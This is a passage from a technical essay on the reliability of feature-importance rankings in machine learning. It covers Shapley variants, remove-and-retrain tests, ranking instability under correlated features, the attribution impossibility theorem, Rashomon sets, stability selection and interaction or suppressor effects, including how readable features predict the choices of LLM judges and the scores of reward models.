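| Shapley value, conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Credit from refitted models, averaged over orders | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.36 |

The first three methods give x₂ a score of zero because changing x₂ never changes f. The conditional version gives it 0.45, its average contribution over the two orders in which x₁ and x₂ can enter. If x₂ enters first, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output by 0.9, and x₁ then adds only 0.1. If x₁ enters first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. Averaging moves x₁ from first place to second, behind x₃. Refitting even ranks x₂ above x₃, although f depends on x₃ but not on x₂.

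### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement in the table has led researchers to dispute which Shapley values are correct. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur and may give implausibly large credit to correlated features.

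The model that Ewald and colleagues trained illustrates the second objection. It contains the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are near-copies, so the two parts cancel in practically every real case. When both inputs equal 2, the interventional version still gives them credits of about +0.72 and −0.72, while the conditional version gives both almost nothing. The interventional credits accurately describe the formula, but they might lead a reader to think that x₁ and x₂ often affect the model's predictions.

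*True to the Model or True to the Data?* addresses the question with an example for each side. The example for the model's side is a lender's logistic regression that predicts whether a borrower will default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This had to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the amount the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The example therefore shows what the values mean but doesn't test them independently.

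To test the case for explaining the data, the researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso model to predict the response and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking. A lasso may select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, including the one that affects the response. Interventional Shapley values give the ignored genes no credit, while conditional values spread credit across the group.

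An analyst can get a similar benefit by changing the model instead of the explanation. In the same study, adding an l2 penalty to the lasso spread the model's weights over correlated genes, and the interventional ranking then recovered more of the true ones. This seems preferable when the goal is to learn about biology, because the ranking still describes an actual model.

The conditional version can also credit a feature that is not an input to the model. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit because it was correlated with the other features. They suggest this could help detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, such as one a lender has deliberately excluded, but acknowledge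 that ordinary correlations could reveal the same thing.

The interventional version is better for finding what a trained model uses, since it gives no credit to an input that cannot affect the output. "Interventional" here means changing a number that goes into the model, so a high score for income in a lending model does not show that raising someone's income would make them more likely to repay.

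### Deleting the inputs at the top of the list

If a ranking is faithful to a model, deleting the top-ranked inputs should harm the model's predictions more than deleting others. But the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training, which can itself harm predictions. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on labelled photographs from ImageNet to an accuracy of 76.68%. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, the accuracy fell to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still in the images.

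Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed *ROAR* (remove and retrain). ROAR uses each attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces a given percentage of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method is judged to be. They trained five networks for each setting and compared the methods with a random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the model.

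Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that compute the attribution for 15 noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squares of the results, and the other takes their variance. Averaging the results without squaring them did worse than using a single attribution.

These results don't show that the methods fail to find the inputs the original network used, because ROAR trains a new model, which can replace the deleted inputs with others. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this criticism, noting that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. We can see the consequences with f = x₁ + 0.6x₃, using average squared error as the loss.

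| Features deleted | Rise in loss without retraining | Rise in loss with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| x₃ | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1.36 | 0.55 |

Without retraining, the best first choice is x₁ and the best pair is x₁ and x₃, the features f uses. With retraining, the best first choice is x₃, because x₂ can stand in for x₁. The best pair is then x₁ and x₂, even though f ignores x₂.

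Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one being explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information is gone, so they recommend testing several levels of deletion. For models that explicitly select features, they advise removing the ignored inputs before retraining. In the example, if x₂ is removed at the start, deleting x₁ again worsens performance by 1.00. The same precaution would make ROAR suitable for a model trained by grafting, but it doesn't help with a network that gives some weight to every pixel.

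Their own artificial example can also be interpreted differently. It has 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label, and all 16 share a source of noise. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they regard as an error of the test. With retraining, it did not fall until they began deleting the informative features. However, a least-squares model can use the twelve features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore probably did rely on the twelve, and the test without retraining correctly measured the effect of losing them.

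An attribution method can score well on ROAR without using any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple example in which the label equals the first of two coin flips. One method correctly reports which flip a given model uses, while another names the first flip for every model. The second method scores better because deleting the first flip always destroys the information about the label.

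To test this in practice, they blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. Another smoothing filter improved it in 74 of them. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant intended to correct some of ROAR's faults.

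Blurring probably improves ROAR results because it causes whole regions to be deleted, and their content is harder to guess from what remains. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks retrained after half the pixels were deleted at random still reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% after a single random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Some of the improvements from blurring were small, but they were so consistent in direction that a modest lead on ROAR is poor evidence of a more faithful ranking.

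### Features that predict a language model's choices

Researchers have applied feature selection to language models that judge which of two responses to a prompt is better. Individual words make poor features here, so researchers must first find features that people can understand. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) collected the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of responses. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the difference between the two embeddings in each pair.

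They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses such a list using a small number of active features. One version had 32 features. Another had 128, and a lasso selected the 32 that best predicted a judge's choices, so this version was a surrogate built by feature selection. A language model described each feature from five examples, and a second language model tested each description on 100 other pairs. For comparison, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the differences vary most. They also trained neural networks to predict the choices and extracted 32 features from their last hidden layer.

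| Source of the 32 features | Features with a valid description | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Sparse autoencoder and lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Trained network and PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Trained network and sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

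Selecting features by lasso raised the AUC by at most 0.02 and left fewer features with valid descriptions. More importantly, the most readable set predicts the judges' choices only moderately well (guessing has an AUC of 0.5). The trained networks show that the same embeddings contain much more information about the choices, so a ranking of the readable features leaves out a large part of what determines a judge's decisions.

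Within these limits, the features showed some differences between the judges and people. All three judges tended to prefer responses that emphasised concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, while human annotators tended to prefer the opposite. The researchers measured each feature's effect as the predicted change in a response's win rate when the feature switches from negative to positive. They describe this as holding the other features constant, but the formula in their appendix controls only for length. Two overlapping features could therefore both get credit for the same preference, as they could in a filter that scores features one at a time.

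Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *What's in My Human Feedback?* and applied it to people's choices in seven datasets. Their readable features had an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a *reward model*, a model trained to score responses as people would. In the LMArena dataset, refusing a request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower, and formatting such as headings and lists was associated with one 19 points higher. The researchers caution that these are correlations, so the features may not have caused the choices.

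In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 87 named attributes, such as clarity, correctness and warmth, instead of discovering features automatically. They asked 21 language models to choose between the responses in 50,013 pairs, and separately to say which response had more of each attribute. They asked each attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, which required 182.7 million queries. They then fitted an l2-penalized logistic regression to predict each language model's choices from its own attribute judgments.

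For the 19 judges in the main analysis, the regressions predicted about 82% of choices correctly. The weights were very similar when the researchers fitted them to different halves of the data, and they differed between judges. Gemma-4-31B, for example, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

A judge that already prefers a response may describe it more favourably on every attribute, which would make its choices easy to predict. Cao and colleagues' results count against a large effect of this kind. When they replaced each judge's attribute judgments with the majority view of all the judges and refitted the weights, accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 82.0%. A bias shared by all the judges could remain.

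In another check, Cao and colleagues replaced every judge's weights with those of a single judge, Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%, even though the correlation between two judges' weights averaged just 0.61. Rather different rankings can therefore predict the same choices almost equally well. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, "not its internal computation".

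Even simple features need this kind of caution. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) fitted a regression to language models' choices between names and between numbers, using features such as length and whether an item came first. A feature's effect in the regression was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the raw win rate of items with that feature.

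Researchers can predict a reward model's scores, and they can also intervene by editing the model or the responses it scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) ranks attributes of responses in two ways and adds the ranks. The first ranking uses the size of the covariance between each attribute and the reward, which is what grafting would compute in its first round with the reward as the target and squared loss. For the second, *BiasReducer* edits the reward model to reduce its dependence on each attribute and measures how much the scores change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible reasons for a reward model's preference, then improves those reasons based on how the model's output changes when the responses are edited.

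Such interventions are worth the trouble because even an exact breakdown of a score may not predict their effects. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models whose score is a weighted sum of the outputs of their internal components, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each component adds to the difference in score between a good response and a bad one. Nadaf compared these contributions with the change in score after swapping a component's activity between the two responses. Across about 695 pairs per model, the average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. A component that adds little to the score directly can still affect it greatly, because later components use its output.

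## Correlated inputs and rankings that change on retraining

When two features carry much the same information, the one added to the model first leaves less for the other to explain. Small differences in the data or training can then determine which feature ranks high and which ranks low or drops off the list.

### Exact copies

Suppose we add an exact copy of x₁ to the earlier three-feature example. Once x₁ is in the model with a weight of 0.9, its loss gradient has size λ, or 0.1, like that of any feature in use after a refit. The copy has the same gradient, which is too small to pass the gradient test, so it never enters. De Kok's statement that the gradient of an identical feature "will amount to zero" once the first is in the model is true only without a penalty.

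The difference matters in practice because the copy sits exactly at the threshold. If the optimiser stops slightly early, with x₁'s weight at 0.899, the copy's gradient is 0.101 and it passes. The copy also passes if an l2 penalty is used alongside the l1 penalty, as the full criterion of Perkins and colleagues allows. Adding an l2 penalty of strength 0.05 to the example reduces x₁'s weight to 0.82. The loss gradient is then 0.18 for both x₁ and the copy, so the copy passes easily, and refitting gives each a weight of 0.43.

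A copy of a feature is exactly as informative as the original, but whether the copy appears on a grafted list depends on the penalty and the optimiser's tolerance. A feature's absence from the list is therefore no evidence that it is irrelevant.

### A small change in the data

Features that are correlated but not identical can trade places in the ranking when the data change. In the original example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ had covariances with y of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and grafting added x₁, then x₃, and left out x₂. Suppose a second sample from the same population has covariances of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.6, with the same correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂.

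| Round | Gradient of x₁ | Gradient of x₂ | Gradient of x₃ | Feature admitted | Weights after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.6 | x₂ | w₂ = 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.177 | active | 0.6 | x₃ | w₂ = 0.87, w₃ = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.177 | active | active | x₁ | w₁ = 0.41, w₂ = 0.51, w₃ = 0.5 |

The feature that was ranked first is now last, and the new first feature is the one that never entered the old model. Yet the old and new models' predictions have a correlation of about 0.98. The new order is also misleading about the new model, in which x₁ and x₂ have similar weights despite being at opposite ends of the list.

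How often this happens depends on the amount of data. If the variables are normally distributed and the noise in y has a variance of 1, x₂ would rank above x₁ in roughly one in ten samples of 50 cases, but almost never in samples of 500. If the two features were equally related to y, their order would depend on chance at any sample size.

### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) formalizes this problem as a theorem. Let φⱼ(f) be the importance score that a method gives to feature j in model f. The paper defines three properties of a ranking.

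- It is *faithful* to f if it puts j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of features oppositely. To prove it, suppose feature j scores higher than k in model f, but k scores higher than j in model f′. A complete ranking must place one above the other. If it places j above k, stability requires the same order for f′, which contradicts faithfulness to f′. If it places k above j, the same contradiction arises with f.

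Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments written in a formal language, so there is little doubt about the theorem. But it nearly restates its premise, and they describe the proof as deliberately simple. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often equally good models rank two features in opposite orders.

They show that this must happen when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If a model scores j above k, swapping those two inputs gives a model with the same expected loss and the opposite order. They also argue that the premise holds for any standard training procedure whenever two features are correlated, but they acknowledge that one step is informal. The argument also relies on a symmetry between the features that correlation does not guarantee. In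 the three-feature example, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 but are not interchangeable, because only x₁ affects y.

In the paper's data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, but none of the pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. The paper's subtitle, which rules out such rankings "under collinearity", is broader than the theorem, which also requires the features to be similarly important.

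### Bounds that rest on further assumptions

The Lean files contain 305 theorems and 16 axioms, or unproved assumptions. The core theorem uses none of the axioms, but many of the numerical results depend on them. Lean can confirm that these results follow from the axioms, but whether the axioms describe real models has to be tested empirically. Writing the proofs formally exposed two contradictions in an earlier version of the assumptions.

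For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits on it. They also assume that the first feature chosen from a correlated group gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as each of the others, where ρ is the correlation. The predicted ratio is 10.3 for ρ = 0.95, but the measured ratio in their simulations was between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on the depth of the trees. They propose a correction for trees with a single split and advise treating all such bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

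They also claim that the ratio is infinite for the lasso at any correlation above zero, because the l1 penalty keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. A calculation with two features shows that this is wrong. Let both have variance 1, correlation ρ and the same covariance c with y, where c exceeds λ. If both weights are positive, the optimum satisfies

w₁ + ρw₂ = c − λ and ρw₁ + w₂ = c − λ,

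so both weights equal

(c − λ)/(1 + ρ).

With c = 0.95, λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, each weight is 0.45, so their ratio is 1. This is the only optimum when ρ is below 1, and grafting also finds it. After the first feature enters with a weight of c − λ, the second has a gradient of c − ρ(c − λ). This exceeds λ by (1 − ρ)(c − λ), so the second feature always passes the test for entry.

The lasso does drop one of two positively correlated features when their covariances differ enough. If the larger covariance is c₁ and the smaller is c₂, the second feature gets a weight of zero when

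c₂ − λ ≤ ρ(c₁ − λ).

In the original example, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 is just below 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so x₂ did not enter. In the second sample, the feature with the smaller covariance had 0.96 − 0.1 = 0.86, well above 0.9 × 0.87 = 0.78, so both features entered. A small change in the data can therefore produce an infinite ratio or remove it.

### How often rankings flip

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about the order of at least one pair of features whose absolute correlation was above 0.5. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

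A dataset counts toward the 68% if even one pair of features in its ranking is unstable, including a pair near the bottom. Datasets with more features have more pairs and so more chances to qualify. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models would miss many pairs whose true rate of disagreement is near 10%. But the estimate could also be too high. If a pair's true rate is 5%, there is a 7.5% chance that three or more of the 20 models will disagree with the rest, and among 50 such pairs, if they were independent, this would almost certainly happen at least once. The survey shows that flips are common somewhere in the list, but it doesn't show that most rankings are unreliable at the top.

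In a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, two measurements of cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance differed in 48% of comparisons between models. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82 but differ clearly in importance, and their order differed in only 2% of comparisons. Some of the instability came from evaluating the models on different patients. When Caraker and colleagues used the same training and test data for every model, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

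Neural networks were less stable, with 87% of pairs unstable across 20 networks trained on the same dataset. Approximation error in the SHAP values explained little of this, since recomputing them repeatedly for one fixed network made only 11% of pairs unstable.

Retraining on the same data gives the same ranking if every step is deterministic. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 of their boosted models gave the same ranking regardless of the seed. Grafting a linear model is also deterministic apart from how it breaks ties, so repeating it on the same data will make its list look stable. An analyst has to change the data to find out how fragile the list is.

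### Averaging over models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models independently and averaging each feature's importance score. In the hospital example, model A uses only the Fahrenheit column. Averaging its scores with those of a mirror-image model that uses only the Celsius column would give the two columns equal scores. The average ranking is stable but not complete, because it contains a tie.

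With real data, two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues compute

Z = |mean difference in score| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

for each pair over M models and report a tie if Z is below 1.96. They recommend at least 25 models for pairs that an initial check with five models flags as unstable.

Because Z grows with √M, any true difference will pass the test if enough models are trained. For worst perimeter and worst area, the mean difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, so Z is about 0.75 with 25 models but would exceed 1.96 with roughly 170. A tie therefore means that the test could not separate the two features with this number of models, and they may still differ in importance.

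Close pairs can also need many models before their order becomes stable. For the same pair, the order still flipped in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models each. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so every average presumably contained the same ones. Bringing the rate down to 5% would take about 120 models by their formula.

Averaging over separately trained models still makes rankings much more stable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* measured the stability of whole rankings on the breast cancer data, with a maximum score of 1. Explaining only the single best model, which is the usual practice, gave a score of 0.376. Averaging over models that differed only in their seeds gave about 0.86, and varying their settings as well raised this to 0.925. On simulated data with correlations of 0.9, a single boosted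 model with as many trees as all the averaged models combined scored 0.938, below both the ordinary single model (0.958) and the averages (about 0.977). Adding trees to one model reinforces its early arbitrary choices, whereas separately trained models make different choices that tend to cancel.

### Sets of near-equally good models

An average doesn't show how much the models disagree. Fisher and colleagues show this by computing the range of model reliance across every model in a chosen class whose expected loss exceeds that of a reference model by at most ε. They call these models a *Rashomon set*, after a film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

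We can work this out for y = x₁ + 0.6x₃ plus noise with variance 1. The best linear model has an average squared error of 1. If ε is 0.1, all three models in the table belong to the set. The last four columns give model reliance.

| Model | Average squared error | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ and x₂ together | x₁ among cases with equal x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 0.6x₃ | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 |
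| 0.3x₁ + 0.63x₂ + 0.6x₃ | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 2.59 | 1.10 |
| 1.7x₁ − 0.63x₂ + 0.6x₃ | 1.09 | 5.87 | 1.73 | 3.07 | 1.59 |

Reliance on x₁ varies from 1.24 to 5.87 among models whose losses differ by less than 10%. The second model relies more on x₂ than on x₁, so the set satisfies the premise of the impossibility theorem even though x₂ has no effect on y. If ε were 0.2, the set would also include 0.9x₂ + 0.6x₃, which ignores x₁. These results depend on ε, which has no natural value. Fisher and colleagues set it to 10% of the loss in an illustration. A hospital that could count the infections missed because of a 5% loss of accuracy might reasonably choose a smaller value.

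For situations like this, Fisher and colleagues propose *conditional* model reliance, which scrambles x₁ only among cases with the same value of x₂. It measures reliance on the information in x₁ that is not in x₂, and its range, given in the last column, is much narrower. Conditional reliance on x₂ is exactly 1 in all three models, because x₂ adds no information about y once x₁ is known. Conditional reliance therefore ranks x₁ above x₂ in every row. But exact matches are rare when features are continuous or numerous, so the analyst usually has to model how the features depend on each other.

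Later studies describe these sets in more detail. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists methods that report the whole distribution of a feature's importance across the set, and others that look for pairs of features in which one is consistently more important. The second kind gives a partial ranking, which leaves a pair unordered when good models rank its features differently.

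*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 near-optimal logistic models, each limited to ten of 1,000 simulated features, and counted how often each feature appeared. Feature 599 replaced feature 600 among the leading features, but the two had similar importance scores across the models. An analyst who examined only one model could have seen one of these features and missed the other.

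A ranking from one model can differ greatly from a ranking based on many. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked features by how much worse the best trees became when each feature was left out, using the single best tree, the best 100 or at least 10,000. It compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Between the rankings from one tree and from at least 10,000, τ was −0.22 on the bank dataset and 0.02 on anneal. With 100 trees instead of one, these values rose to 0.64 and 0.59. On other datasets, τ was around 0.7 even for one tree. A small decision tree uses few features, which probably makes its ranking of the rest especially arbitrary.

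Such disagreements can also occur without strong correlation. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* examined models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, using features that overlapped little. Race was important in the best model, but its average importance across 350 nearly optimal models was indistinguishable from zero. Age ranked last in the best model but had moderate importance across the set. The result suggests that a good model doesn't need race, but it would not excuse a court that used the best model, which did rely on race.

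### Stability selection

Resampling the data can also show which features in a list are robust. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposed a procedure that works with any selection method, including grafting. The analyst runs the selection on a random half of the cases, repeats this perhaps 100 times with a new random half each time, and keeps the features selected in more than a set share of the runs. Under certain conditions, the procedure limits the expected number of false selections.

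Correlated features can each fall below a selection-frequency threshold even when every run selects one of them. Suppose that each of 100 runs selects one of two near-copies at random, and that 90 of the runs also select a weaker, unrelated feature. Each near-copy is selected in about 50% of runs, so a threshold of 60% excludes both and keeps the weaker feature.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that the lasso can behave this way. In their setting, y depends on a hidden variable and, less strongly, on an observed feature x₃. The analyst has two equally noisy measurements of the hidden variable. As the number of cases grows and the measurement noise shrinks at a suitable rate, the lasso path almost certainly starts with one of the two measurements, each equally likely, and then adds x₃ before the other. At 10,000 cases, the noise level in the theorem corresponds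 to a correlation of about 0.97 between the two measurements. The result supports the common belief that the lasso picks one feature from a correlated group, but only for the early part of the path. The second measurement may still enter later, as the calculation with equal covariances showed.

In a simulation, Faletto and Bien generated 200 cases with ten noisy measurements of a hidden variable, ten weaker relevant features and 80 irrelevant ones. Any one of the noisy measurements would have predicted the outcome better than any other single feature, but many of the weaker features had higher stability scores. For most model sizes, the features chosen by stability selection predicted new data less accurately than those chosen by the lasso alone. A reproducible ranking can therefore put the most useful features too low.

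They solve this by scoring groups. A group's score is the share of runs that select at least one of its members, so the group of near-copies in the earlier example would score 100%. To use the group in a model, they replace it with a weighted average of its members, which can predict better than any one member because the measurement errors partly cancel.

### Ranking groups of features

Grouping also works for a model that is already trained. If we scramble the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns together, so that each patient gets another patient's temperature in both, the effect is the same for models A and B. Scrambling Celsius alone has no effect on model A but harms model B. In the table of near-optimal models, reliance on x₁ and x₂ together varies only from 2.59 to 3.07, because the models differ mostly in how they divide the same information between the two features. A group score doesn't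 measure that division, which is what changes most on retraining.

Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a correlated group's total importance with a warning that the order within the group is unstable. They group features whose correlations are above 0.5, but this rule can put nearly unrelated features in the same group. In the earlier example of hospital stays, the nurse's rating had a correlation of 0.6 with the severity of each of two unrelated injuries. The rule would group all three features and hide that the two injuries contribute separately.

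*Interpreting neural decoding models using grouped model reliance* adjusts group scores for size, to avoid favouring frequency bands of brain activity that contain more variables. This makes sense if each variable adds information of its own, but it is misleading if the extra variables are copies. For example, recording temperature in a third unit would lower the temperature group's score without changing how much the predictions depend on temperature.

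### The ranking of one deployed model

A ranking can be correct for the model it describes even if it changes when the model is retrained. A ranking that puts Celsius last is correct for model A, whatever the correct ranking is for model B. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because a ranking can be both faithful and complete if it is allowed to differ between models. Caraker and colleagues agree that this holds for a fixed model. For debugging such a model, they recommend reporting its own scores with a warning about instability.

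Their lending example shows why the distinction matters. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection varied between models. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable reason, which they present as the solution for lenders who must explain a refusal. But if the model that rejected an applicant relied mainly on salary and the average ranks bonuses first, the stable explanation gives the wrong reason for that decision. The lender should explain the model it used, and could add that salary and bonuses are nearly interchangeable.

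A ranking must be stable across retraining if it is used to support a claim about more than one model, such as a claim about the lender's training procedure or next year's version. Stability also matters to a regulator, because a lender could retrain with different seeds until a proxy for race ranked low, while its decisions hardly changed. The regulator would learn more from the model's reliance on the whole correlated group, or from the range of reliance across models that perform almost equally well, than from one feature's rank.

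This defence of single-model rankings applies only to scores computed from the deployed model itself. A grafted list comes from training a new model and may not describe even that model, as the second sample showed. De Kok read his top twenty features partly as evidence of preferences in written Dutch, so most of them should reappear when grafting is run on resampled sentences.

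## Inputs that matter only together, and inputs selected by chance

A ranking may be the same for every resample of the data and still omit features that determine the outcome. This can happen when features matter only in combination, because methods that add one feature at a time score each candidate by what it alone adds to the current model.

### A product of two features

Suppose patients recover if they take both of two drugs or neither, but not if they take only one. Let x₁ and x₂ be +1 for a patient who takes the drug and −1 for one who doesn't, and let y be +1 for recovery and −1 otherwise. Then y = x₁x₂. If half the patients take each drug, independently of the other, the gradient of x₁ at the start has size

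E(x₁y) = E(x₁²x₂) = E(x₂) = 0,

and the same holds for x₂. Linear grafting therefore adds neither drug, whatever the value of λ. Correlation filters, the gain rule and forward selection also give both drugs a score of zero.

For a linear model, this is the correct result. With both drugs in the model, the average squared error is 1 + w₁² + w₂², which is lowest when both weights are zero. A neural network could use the drugs, but grafting doesn't select them there either. In the network that Perkins and colleagues build, each new hidden unit starts with a connection to one feature. The gradient for that connection is again zero, so training stops before the network has any hidden units.

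A network with two hidden units, each connected to both drugs with weights of size 3, can lower the logistic loss from 0.69 to about 0.35. With λ = 0.01, the penalty on the four connections is only 0.12, much less than the reduction in loss. Grafting can't reach this network because no single connection lowers the loss on its own.

The gradients are exactly zero only because half the patients take each drug. If 60% took each drug, each would have a correlation of about 0.2 with recovery and could enter the model. But each drug alone would explain only about 4% of the variance in recovery, even though the two together explain all of it.

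The most direct remedy is to include products among the candidates. The feature x₁x₂ has a gradient of 1 and enters immediately. However, 1,000 features have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A program can save time by trying only products of features already in the model, but then it would never try x₁x₂.

Another remedy is to start with all the features. Backward elimination keeps both drugs if the model can represent their product. An analyst can also train a network on all the inputs and then shuffle each column, which here raises the average squared error from 0 to 2 for either drug. However, training has to find the interaction despite all the irrelevant inputs, which may take many cases. LassoNet's earlier success with exclusive-or, which is essentially the same function as x₁x₂, shows that training can find such an interaction.

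Even then, a ranking of single features describes the result poorly. Shuffling both drugs together also raises the error by 2, so the two scores of 2 measure one shared effect. If an analyst credits each drug with the improvement from adding it to a flexible model, the drug added second gets all the credit.

### Features that cancel noise

A feature can also improve predictions without being related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of blood pressure that is due to age. This makes age a *suppressor*, a feature that helps only by removing noise from another feature.

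*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case with x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise unrelated to y. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives y exactly, although x₂ alone cannot predict y.

Suppose y and η both have variance 1, and we standardise the features. At the start, the gradient of x₁ is 0.71 and that of x₂ is zero, so a correlation filter would rank x₂ last. With squared loss and λ = 0.1, x₁ enters with a weight of 0.61. The gradient of x₂ then rises to 0.43, so x₂ can enter, but only after any unrelated feature with a larger gradient. If λ is above 0.29, x₂ never enters, because the penalty keeps the weight of x₁ so small that cancelling the noise in x₁ would reduce the loss by less than it would add to the penalty.

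Many methods give a suppressor a substantial score once it is in the model. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores for a more general version of the example, in which the noise in the two features is partly correlated. Gradients and permutation importance both gave x₂ a nonzero score whenever the noise was correlated at all. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP among the other methods that do this.

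They consider this a failure because they think a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. That requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the disease, but the score correctly describes the model, which does use x₂.

The difference matters when the feature is a protected attribute. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a hiring model may put weight on one because it predicts performance in the data, or because subtracting it removes an irrelevant group difference from another feature. An importance score doesn't distinguish the two cases, but the covariance between the attribute and the model's output can help. For x₁ − x₂, x₂ has a large weight but zero covariance with the output, so the predictions do not vary with x₂ in the data.

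### The largest of many chance correlations

One-at-a-time selection can also add features that have no connection with the target. With m cases, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the target varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√m. The probability that its size exceeds t is at most about e^(−mt²/2). Among p irrelevant features, the expected number above t is therefore at most about p·e^(−mt²/2), which equals 1 when

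t = √(2 ln p / m).

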